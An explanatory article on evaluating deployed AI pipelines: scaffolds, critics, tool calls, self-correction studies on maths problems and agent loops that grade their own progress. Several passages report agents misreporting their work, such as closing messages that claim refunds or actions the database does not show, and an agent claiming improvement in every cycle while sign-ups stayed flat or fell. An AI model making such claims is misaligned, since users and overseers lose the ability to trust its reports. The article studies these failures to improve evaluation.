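# Evaluating AI products that critique themselves, retrieve documents and call tools

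## What a deployed pipeline contains and what an evaluator can see

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that generates text in response to an input. Most people use one through a product, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or a customer-service desk. The product also contains software that writes instructions for the model, fetches documents for it, runs programs on its behalf and filters its answers. The model may run several times before the user sees any output. Developers and outside researchers test these systems by calling the model directly or by using the product, and the two methods can give different results.

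Here, "base model" means the trained language model called directly, without the surrounding product. Elsewhere, it can mean a model before fine-tuning, the further training that makes it follow instructions. The deployed pipeline is everything that turns a user's request into an answer or an action. It includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and calls it in a loop. Many authors call this the "harness". In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an "agent" (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating the harness and model together.

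### A refund request, step by step

A fictional online shop uses an AI assistant to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle, order 4471, arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for the money back.

The scaffold begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that the shop wrote and the customer never sees. It sets the tone, requires a human for refunds above $200 and lists the tools the model may use. In the next step, retrieval, the scaffold searches the shop's policy files and places the best-matching passages in the model's input, beside the customer's message. The model has no other source for the shop's rules, so an outdated file can lead to a decision based on outdated rules.

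The model now writes a draft containing a decision (refund $51, after a 15% restocking fee) and a reply to the customer. The scaffold passes the draft to a critic, which can be another model or the same model prompted to look for errors. The critic outputs a note that the fee does not apply to damaged goods. With that note in its input, the model writes a revision that refunds the full $60. Drafting, criticism and revision form a critique-and-revise loop, which a scaffold may run once or many times.

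No money has been refunded yet. A model only produces text, so to act it has to write a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to run something outside the model. Here the model requests the payment system's refund function, with the order number and the amount as inputs. The payment system returns a result, such as a confirmation number. Web searches, calculators and database queries work the same way.

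Before the reply is sent, a safety filter checks it for problems such as another customer's address. Other safeguards screen the incoming request. When a safeguard stops the model, some products let a second model answer instead. This is called a fallback, and the user may not notice the switch. If no safeguard stops the model, the customer reads, "We have issued your refund of $60."

### The message and the database

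That sentence is only a claim, and it cannot create the refund, which is a row in the shop's payment database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in this scheme only writing changes the stored state. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight booking, where the outcome is the reservation in the database, regardless of the agent's last message. The message and the outcome can differ without any change to the software. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog, Banerjee describes two runs of identical code and prompts in which one makes the tool call and the other only describes making it.

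Agents commonly fail this way. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of a simulated customer-service benchmark, of which 1,730 failed. In just under half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action that the database did not show. The figure for telecom was 3%. The simulated customer could also check the state in telecom tasks, which may explain the lower rate, but Advani had only one such domain and does not treat the difference as causal.

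A critic is weak protection against this. Advani asked five language models to pick out the false successes in transcripts, using five different prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, while a simple classifier built on word frequencies reached 0.83. The five models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a more basic problem is that the refund assistant's critic runs before the tool call, so it has no information about whether the refund went through.

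An agent can also tell the user something true while leaving the database wrong. In one recorded run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent correctly told a customer that a purchase had earned 155 loyalty points, but it had repeated the checkout, so the balance was 310. A model judge (a language model that scores another system's output) passed the conversation, while a program that compared the balance with the expected value caught the error.

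Even a tool's own reply may not show whether a change took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models twelve tasks in which the first attempt to change something returned an ambiguous status. The change had taken effect in half of the runs, but the reply was the same either way. The agents completed 67 of the 180 runs in which the change had taken effect and 14 of the 180 in which it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply came up, the agent neither looked up the state successfully nor retried successfully. Some of these models were very weak (three finished none of the ordinary tasks), so the rates are poor evidence of how the best current agents would perform. The design still shows why an evaluator should query the database itself rather than infer its contents from a tool's reply.

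### Two histories behind one message

Suppose the shop's assistant handles the same request twice, on Monday and on Tuesday.

| Stage | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Current policy | Last year's policy |
| Draft | Refund $51, less a fee | Refund $60 |
| Critic | No fee on damaged goods | No objection |
| Revision | Refund $60 | Unchanged |
| Refund tool | Payment system confirms | Request times out |
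| Safety filter | Passes the reply | Passes the reply |
| Message | "We have issued your refund of $60." | "We have issued your refund of $60." |
| Database | One refund of $60 | No refund |

On Tuesday the scaffold sent the finished reply without waiting for confirmation. An evaluator's access to the pipeline determines how much of this they can work out.

An evaluator who sees only the final output has the customer's request and the assistant's reply. These are identical on both days, so neither a human nor a model judge can use them to tell the two cases apart. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this kind of evaluation on a simulated support desk. A script handled cases correctly, and a second program then made a single edit to each correct run, such as deleting the eligibility check before a refund. Four of the six types of edit left the reply unchanged. A model judge that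 saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions equally often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

Checking the database would distinguish Monday from Tuesday, but it would not catch every one of Mohammadi's faults, because an agent that skips the eligibility check can still refund the right amount to the right account. How often real agents commit such faults is less certain. When a model instead of the script ran Mohammadi's desk for 60 cases, the rule checker found only one type of fault, stopping too early, and that one does change the reply. Cao and colleagues report far more violations on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated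 airline and retail service, where 27% to 78% of three models' successes involved some violation of procedure or of the customer's stated wishes. This range is not an estimate of invisible faults, because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, was one of the three models tested, and a careful reader of the conversation could have spotted some of the violations.

A transcript is the record of a run, with the model's messages, tool calls and tool results. Products often show only part of it. Suppose the evaluator of the refund assistant can see the tool calls and their results but not the system prompt, the retrieved passages or the exchange with the critic. The evaluator would see Tuesday's timeout but miss the outdated policy, and would think the model reached Monday's judgement on its first attempt, when it did so only after criticism. These gaps are hard to notice from a partial transcript, because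 a product with no critic looks the same as one whose critic is hidden. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so even well-placed evaluators can struggle to reconstruct what the agent was given.

Full logs show an evaluator what happened on each day, but finding out which events affected the result requires rerunning the pipeline. Tuesday's log shows the wrong policy file, yet the amount was right. To learn whether the file makes a difference, the evaluator has to rerun the request with the current file or run a batch of other requests with the old one. Repeated runs also distinguish a one-off timeout from one that occurs on every tenth request. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box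 Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the limits of reruns for investigators of AI incidents: the document store changes, and the provider may update the model without notice, so that a later run tests a different system. Logs also don't contain the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so the evaluator can only infer why the model put a fee in Monday's draft.

The usual names for levels of access have inconsistent meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and tool traces but no weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for limited access to the model's internals, such as its activations, without pipeline logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box".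 Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box" alone whether an evaluator had access to the tool calls.

### Why one score cannot reveal the model's share

The same difficulty returns when an evaluator adds up many runs into a score. Write S for the score. Then

S = f(m, c, t, b, g, j)

where m is the model, c the scaffold, t the tools together with whatever content they and the retrieval step return, b the budget of time, text and attempts, g the safeguards and j the scoring method. The particular setting of all six is the system under test, the exact configuration that the score describes. (Strictly, j belongs to the test and not to the product, but a score means nothing without it.) An evaluator may know every one of the six and still be unable to work out how much of S is due to m, because a single score contains no information about what S would have been with another model in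 the same place. This is the identification problem.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, where agents had to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold made all the decisions that mattered, including when to retry and what to submit. The scorer checked only the form of the submission, so invented data scored as well as correct data. When the researchers let the models make the decisions and compared submissions with the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to zero. Changing only the scaffold or only the scorer would not have been enough. Their rule is that a score supports a claim about the model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark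 is meant to measure. Otherwise the evaluator should give those decisions to the model or report the result as a score for the whole system. For example, if the refund scaffold always runs the eligibility check in fixed code, a perfect eligibility score reflects the code rather than the model.

The scoring term alone can change a result substantially. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of thirteen agents on the airline part of τ-bench, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Dropping those tasks raised the average share of tasks that the same agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

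Even with many tests, an evaluator generally can't divide the credit for a product's score between the model and the critic, because the components interact. Suppose, with invented figures, that with current policy files the refund assistant handles 92 of 100 requests correctly with a critic and 84 without one. With last year's files it handles 70 either way, because the critic checks the draft against the same wrong text. The critic therefore adds eight points or none, depending on which files the assistant retrieves.

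Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this in statistical form. Over a grid of models and scaffolds, the variance of the scores (how widely they spread) splits into three parts:

Var(S) = model part + scaffold part + interaction part

They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the last two parts together outweigh the first, and experiments that change only the scaffold find large effects. Whether or not that ordering holds everywhere, the formula implies that estimating the parts takes a whole grid of scores and that the estimates apply only to that grid. A different selection of scaffolds would give the model a different share.

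### Three questions and the systems they need

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that much of the confusion around benchmarks comes from treating different aims as interchangeable. Separating capability, product behaviour and responsibility helps when evaluating pipelines, because each calls for testing a different system.

Capability is the best a model can do. Measuring it requires elicitation, the effort to draw out that best performance. For the refund assistant, that would mean accurate policy files, a well-made critic, a generous budget and no filter that cuts off answers. Safeguards matter a good deal in tests for dangerous abilities because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they can hide how capable the model underneath a released product is. The measured score is a lower bound on capability, because if the best scaffold anyone tried gets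 92 requests right, a better one might get 97.

Someone deciding whether to deploy the assistant to real customers needs to test the shipped configuration, including its stale files, timeouts and filter, under realistic customer behavior. A strong capability score can be misleading for this decision. Kirgis and colleagues looked at τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for a refund or an upgrade that policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Consistency also matters, because an assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts will get three in a row right only about 42% of the time if the attempts are independent.

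Finding out which component caused a result requires comparing at least two systems that differ only in that component. To isolate the model's effect, an evaluator changes the model and keeps everything else the same. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call for a common scaffold for such comparisons, which they distinguish from asking which finished product works best. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, likewise recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products for finding out what is possible at the frontier. However, a standard scaffold may suit one model better than another, so the ranking may not hold for other scaffolds.

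Evaluators can test any other component by ablation, which means removing or changing it and measuring the effect on the result. Tracing a particular failure to its source is harder, because an early fault can surface several steps later. Even a simple ablation can change more than one thing. Removing the critic from the refund assistant also removes a model call and a second attempt at the reply, so it shrinks both the scaffold and the budget b. If the score drops, the cause may be the loss of the criticism or just the loss of the second attempt. A fair test would give the version without a critic the same number of calls, using the extra ones for something else, such as fresh drafts.

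## Self-correction on maths problems: does critique improve the answer?

Maths problems are convenient for testing a critic because a program can compare the final number with a known answer before and after a revision. Researchers call it self-correction when a language model reviews and rewrites its own work, and intrinsic self-correction when it does so without outside help such as a calculator, a search result or a human hint. A model reviewing its own arithmetic this way has only the problem and its draft to work from, whereas the refund assistant's critic could check the draft against a policy file.

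In 2023 several research groups reported that such loops raised scores considerably. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran some of the same tests and found that the gains disappeared when the loop had no access to the correct answers. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores below don't describe current models. But their objections to how earlier studies measured self-correction apply to any pipeline with a critic.

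### The 2023 experiment

The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. Huang and colleagues also used CommonSenseQA, which is multiple choice, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. The model first answered the question. In each round of self-correction, it received a prompt to review its answer and find problems, then answered again with its own feedback in view. One round took three calls to the model in total, and two rounds took five.

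Sometimes this worked. One problem asked for the cost of party bags at $2 each, with 16 people invited and 0.75 bags needed per invitation because a quarter of guests would not come. GPT-3.5 applied the reduction twice and answered $18. On review it noticed the slip and gave the right answer, $24. Over the whole test, though, accuracy on GSM8K went down:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
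|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

No model's final accuracy was higher than its initial accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. Some of the drops in the table mean little. To save money, the researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on 200 problems, so GPT-4 Turbo's final drop was only three correct answers. GPT-4 dropped by 13 and Llama 2 by 51.

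To check whether a bad review prompt was to blame, Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Llama 2's GSM8K score after one round of review ranged from 43.5% to 58.0% depending on the wording, but no wording improved on the first answers. Their explanation is that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. They add that a request for review is itself an extra prompt, which can lead the model away from an answer that was already its best.

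*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on classification questions and challenged every answer, right or wrong. All ten lost accuracy. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23, although neither phrase contained any information about the question. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6 points because most of its original answers were right.

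### Where the earlier gains came from

Two of the methods that had reported gains, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The scaffold compared each attempt with the answer key and had the model try again only if it was wrong. Researchers call this an oracle. When Huang and colleagues added one to their own loop, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

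Nearly all of the second gain could have come from telling the model which answers were wrong and letting it try again. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. On the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, a program that guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out would be expected to get a quarter right on its first retry and another quarter on its second. That alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%. The critique may have contributed something further. A deployed maths assistant doesn't get this feedback, because a user who already had the correct answers would not need the assistant.

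Another gain came from a feedback prompt containing an instruction that should have been in the first prompt. Self-Refine, a third method, included a task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. Coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 82% on the first attempt and fell to 75% after the Self-Refine loop.

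### The arithmetic of revision

A short formula shows why a critic that fixes many errors can still lower a score. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of those right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. After the revision, a right answer must either have been right and survived, which happens for a(1 − h) of all problems, or have been wrong and been repaired, which happens for (1 − a)c. Adding the two gives the new accuracy:

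a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a = 0.80, h = 0.10 and c = 0.30. Out of 100 problems the model first gets 80 right. Revision spoils 8 of them and repairs 6 of the other 20, which leaves 78:

a′ = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

This critic is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it still lowers accuracy by two points, to 0.78, because there are four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. A stopping rule that protects right answers, as the oracle did, sets h to zero and gives an accuracy of 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86. The model and its ability to repair errors are the same in both cases, so the whole eight-point difference comes from using the answer key to decide when to stop.

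Revision helps only when (1 − a)c is larger than ah, which means that c/h must exceed a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises steeply. At 75% initial accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoiling rate, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times. The example critic has a ratio of exactly 3, so it would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lower the accuracy of any model that starts above 75%. A loop that helped last year's model can therefore harm a more accurate successor, even if the critic's rates stay the same.

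*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if h and c stay the same from round to round, accuracy drifts towards c/(c + h), wherever it started, so more rounds can't make up for a low ratio of c to h. In the example, accuracy falls to 78%, 76.8% and then about 76.1%, approaching a limit of 75%. With h at zero the limit is 100%, which is one reason why results in oracle experiments keep improving with more rounds. Yang and colleagues found that the predicted curves fitted five rounds of real revision well, on eight models and a range of tasks. However, the theory assumes that the rates are constant, and a later experiment on exact feedback gives reason to doubt this.

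### What else the same calls could buy

As with the refund assistant's critic, a fair test compares the review loop with an alternative that uses the same number of model calls. The standard alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model solves the problem several times from scratch and the scaffold returns the most common final answer. This works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce many different ones.

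Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's solutions. On GSM8K, an old version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 83.0% when three copies debated for two rounds, which takes nine responses. Debate slightly beat a vote among three answers (82.5%), the baseline its inventors had used, but scored about five points lower than a vote among nine answers (88.2%), which takes the same number of responses.

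They did not compare the vote with their own review loop, which had already done worse than a single answer. That comparison is essential, though, for any loop that does show a gain. The number of responses is also a crude measure of computation. A critique call has to read the draft as well as the problem, and one call to a recent model can produce a few words or many pages, so the total amount of text processed is a better measure. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, so it suits numerical answers but not proofs. The nearest equivalent for proofs is to generate several complete ones and have a checker choose one.

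### Finding an error and fixing it

The repair rate c combines the ability to notice a mistake with the ability to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to puzzles such as sorting words or doing multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where it was. GPT-4, the best of five models, found the exact step (or correctly reported no mistake) 53% of the time.

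The second test gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The scaffold cut the solution off just before the bad step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. On puzzles that involve tracking objects as people swap them, this repaired 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the right ones. It could spoil right answers because some solutions reach them despite containing a mistake. Cutting at a random step instead repaired only 20% of the wrong answers, so knowing the mistake's location more than doubled the repair rate from another try alone.

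Even if every mistake were correctly located, those same rates would raise a model's overall score from 50% to 68.6% but lower a score of 99% to 92.8%. Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect error-finders and found that, on most of the tasks, corrected answers began to outnumber right answers made wrong once the finder was right about 60–70% of the time. That threshold applies to their sample, in which 85% of the answers were wrong on most tasks. If most answers were right, the finder would have to be much more accurate.

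Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) later made some progress in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had models write their reasoning one complete step at a time, and found that the models could then identify the first wrong step more reliably than in ordinary free-flowing text. When an oracle had confirmed that the answer was wrong, the method repaired enough answers for what they call a 15–31% lift. Judging whether there was an error at all remained the hard part. When the model had to do this itself, the result was much more modest, with the method matching or beating other self-correction loops.

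### Tools, training and systems that verify

Outside tools can help find errors that a model misses in its own work. In CRITIC, a method that Gou and colleagues published in 2023, the model checks its draft with tools such as a search engine or a calculator and uses the results in its critique. Self-correction became significantly weaker without this outside feedback, and Huang and colleagues cite CRITIC in support of their own view. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly found that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available. It found no earlier study in which feedback from a model that was only prompted was enough on general tasks. If a calculator improves the answers, the product is better, but the improvement is weak evidence that the model can spot bad arithmetic on its own.

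The survey's other exception was large-scale fine-tuning. SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which turn out well) to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. This changes the model rather than the scaffold. The training may also improve first answers, which can be mistaken for better self-correction, so an evaluator has to compare the trained model's revision with its first answer as well as with the untrained model's score.

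*S²R* (2025), another training method, reports how well a small Llama model judged first answers on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. When the model checked by solving the problem again, it recognised 87% of the right answers as right and 67% of the wrong ones as wrong. When it checked the answer without re-solving, it recognised 77% and 78%. If a loop revises only the answers the check rejects, re-solving puts 13% of right answers at risk of being made wrong, against 23% for the direct check, but it leaves 33% of wrong answers unrevised, against 22%. Which check is better depends on how often the model's first answers are right, so a developer might reasonably switch from the direct check to re-solving as the model improves.

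Systems that generate a solution, verify it and revise it have since been tested on competition problems, where the effect of the critic is less clear. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compares such a loop with and without its critic stage. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the critic raised the score on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, from 0% to 6.67%, or two of the 30 problems. On AMC, an easier competition, the score went from 27.5% to 32.5%, and on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%, which is 12 more problems out of 500. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 65.0% to 67.5% on AMC. The consistent direction is mildly encouraging, but the individual differences are small enough to be luck, and neither model's results are much evidence of how a critic would affect a frontier system working on research mathematics.

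### When the feedback is perfect

All of this might suggest that reliable feedback is the only thing missing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a study from September 2026, tested that idea directly. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, so that the feedback was always correct and complete. In one family of tasks the model had to write a text of an exact length that contained certain words or phrases. After each draft the program reported the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any required words that were missing. The model had up to eight revisions, and the loop stopped at the first draft that met every rule. There were 480 cases in each of three families. A selection of the exact-length results follows:

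| Model | First draft | After one revision | After up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Almost all the first drafts failed, and the models' first-draft scores were within about seven points of each other. After eight revisions, the scores ranged from 1.5% to 99.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, finished far ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which nobody could have predicted from the first-draft scores. An evaluator could learn very little about the pipeline here from the score for a model's direct answer. Results in the other two task families were less extreme. On tasks about where particular words must appear, GPT-5.6 Sol met every rule on 72% of first drafts and 99.8%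 of final drafts.

Like the oracle experiments, this loop leaves right answers alone, so its scores couldn't fall. That is legitimate here because a real product can count words without an answer key. A product can check code in a similar way by running tests, but it can't do this for ordinary maths problems unless the solution is in a form that a computer can check.

To test whether some models simply started from better drafts, Jiang and colleagues also gave two models the same drafts. On drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM itself in 8.3%, so the difference came from how they revised. Failed runs often got stuck, and in 85% of the exact-length failures the model at some point repeated an earlier draft character for character. Deleting the earlier conversation made stuck models much more likely to write something new, but success rose by only 11 percentage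 points for Llama and 5 for GLM.

The repair rate, c, falls as the loop goes on, because the cases left after eight rounds are the ones the model is bad at fixing. If c stayed constant and right answers were protected, enough rounds would solve everything. When the researchers let 144 failed runs continue to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded and another 19 ran out of room for text. The study contains no mathematics, and the program finds all the errors in these tasks. The study therefore measures only the second of the two abilities that Tyen and colleagues separated, the ability to correct errors, and shows that many models lack that one too.

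### Does the 2023 conclusion still hold?

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested whether models improve their answers by repeatedly correcting them without outside feedback. They used GSM8K, the harder MATH benchmark and a set of yes/no questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. Self-correction avoided harm only when the spoiling rate, the share of correct answers that revision made wrong, was below about 0.5%. A limit this strict is to be expected for models that are nearly always right at the first attempt, because they have few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify before revising cut its spoiling rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Careful prompting can therefore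 prevent the damage, but it leaves accuracy roughly where it started. Liu and Meng think that real gains require models to fix a larger share of their wrong answers, which probably has to come from training.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. Self-review improved the average score of five fairly recent models on every benchmark they tried. The gain was largest on SAT, a logic puzzle where each variable must be set to true or false so that a long formula is true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and review removed about two thirds of the errors. Gains were smaller on harder reasoning tests, particularly for Gemini Pro, the strongest model. The study used no standard maths benchmark. It also compared two or three model calls with one, so some of the improvement may have come from simply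 making another attempt.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. One of the tests that Stav and colleagues used was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions on which even Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 34.2%, so there were few correct answers for critique to spoil. Liu and Meng worked partly with school problems that current models almost always solve, which left few wrong answers to fix.

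Recent reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often check and revise it as they go, so the "first answer" in a modern test may already include several corrections. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, found that reasoning models gained little from an added correction loop and took much longer with it. The small gain is not evidence that current models can't correct their reasoning, because some of them do so before the external critic sees a draft. The 2023 result still supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't assume another round of "check your work" will help, and that it may do harm on problems the model already handles well.

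### What the last draft leaves out

Results on Humanity's Last Exam also show how an overall score can hide the harm a review does. After self-review, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose only slightly, from 34.2% to 35.4%. The breakdown by Stav and colleagues shows that the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3% of the questions and a wrong answer to a right one on 10.6%. It therefore spoiled 27% of its right answers and corrected 16% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because wrong answers were so common.

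Scores from before and after a review are more informative than a single score, but they may only narrow down how many answers the review repaired and spoiled. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of review. Reitich calculated that the review repaired between none and all nine of the wrong answers and spoiled between 8 and 17 of the right ones. In the oracle version, a rule made it impossible to spoil right answers, so GPT-4's final score of 195 means it repaired exactly four wrong ones. An evaluator needs to know that such a rule was in force to draw that conclusion.

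A product's final score doesn't show whether its critic helps. A product that scores 78% might use a model that starts at 80% and loses two points to its critic, or one that starts at 60% and has a critic that spoils 5% of right answers and repairs a little over half of the wrong ones. Removing the critic would raise the first product's score by two points and lower the second's by 18. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs every draft scored on the same problems, along with the rule that ended the loop and any feedback the model received. The evaluator also needs to measure the rates of spoiled and repaired answers again when the inputs change. In one of Reitich's tests, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. When it was also given material from a second model, it broke 100.

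Even a full record of the reasoning can mislead if it doesn't mark where each piece of text came from. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks calculations while the model is still writing. When a check fails, the software stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a correction worded as if the model had written it, beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct". The model then continues from the correction. The system makes no extra model call, so counting calls would not reveal the checker, and anyone reading the finished text would naturally assume the model caught the mistake itself.

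## Agent loops that judge their own progress

An agent whose goal is to get more people to sign up for a website has no answer key to be graded against, as a model taking a maths test does. Developers still run agents on goals like this for weeks, in a loop where the agent makes a change, an evaluator decides whether to keep it, and the next cycle starts from the result. If the evaluator is wrong often enough, the log fills with accepted changes while the website does no better. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call this a "progress mirage".

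The study began with a real case. A consumer web service ran an agent loop for six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged each cycle from its own transcript and accepted it if it had produced a new way of analysing the problem. All 57 cycles that it evaluated passed, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The operators then added a separate evaluator, which ran on its own schedule and read the service's databases, web analytics and version history (the record of code changes). When the metrics hadn't changed and the agent had released nothing, this evaluator wrote a rejection file that the next cycle had to read first. The agent soon began releasing changes instead of writing analyses. But the operators had changed both the standard for success and the evaluator's access to information, so it isn't clear which change made the difference.

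### The sign-up experiment

Park and Choi built a small web app with a landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text, and asked an agent to edit it so that more users signed up. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users signed up, based on four properties of the page: whether it had a clear sign-up button, how much data it loaded, how many steps it required and how long the text was. The agent could not reach the simulator over the network, and the researchers checked this at the start of every run.

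The experiment compared three evaluators using the same agent. The first relied on the agent's own report and kept any change the agent had made and explained. The second was a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact edits and its own past verdicts, but had no access to the sign-up count. Its prompt included an instruction to reject changes by default and a warning that decorative additions can put users off. The third kept a change only if the sign-up count rose. The software undid every rejected change. The agent ran three times with each evaluator, for six cycles per run, from an average starting count of 33.3 sign-ups.

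| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that lowered sign-ups | Highest count, on average | Final count, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 of 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model as judge | 9 of 18 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 8 of 18 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the main experiment, including those with rejected changes, but sign-ups did not rise in 30 of them. In one run that relied on self-report, the log recorded six improvements in a row. The first three changes removed needless steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial. Each is standard marketing advice, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

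The stronger judge was more careful, but it still accepted 4 of 10 harmful changes and rejected 3 of 8 helpful ones. One change that it accepted as clean and helpful reduced sign-ups by 23 because it made the page heavier. The judge could work out from the files how heavy the page was, but not how strongly the simulated users would react.

Park and Choi also ran a control task in which the files contained everything the judge needed. The page had to meet five written requirements, such as having an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task, the same judge accepted no useless changes, while the self-report version still accepted them half the time. The judge's trouble on the first task therefore came at least partly from missing information.

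Another variant tested whether the outside evaluator had helped mainly by giving the agent useful numbers. The agent saw only whether a change had passed, and the average final count was 110, close to the 113 with full feedback. The benefit apparently came from the decision about which changes to keep.

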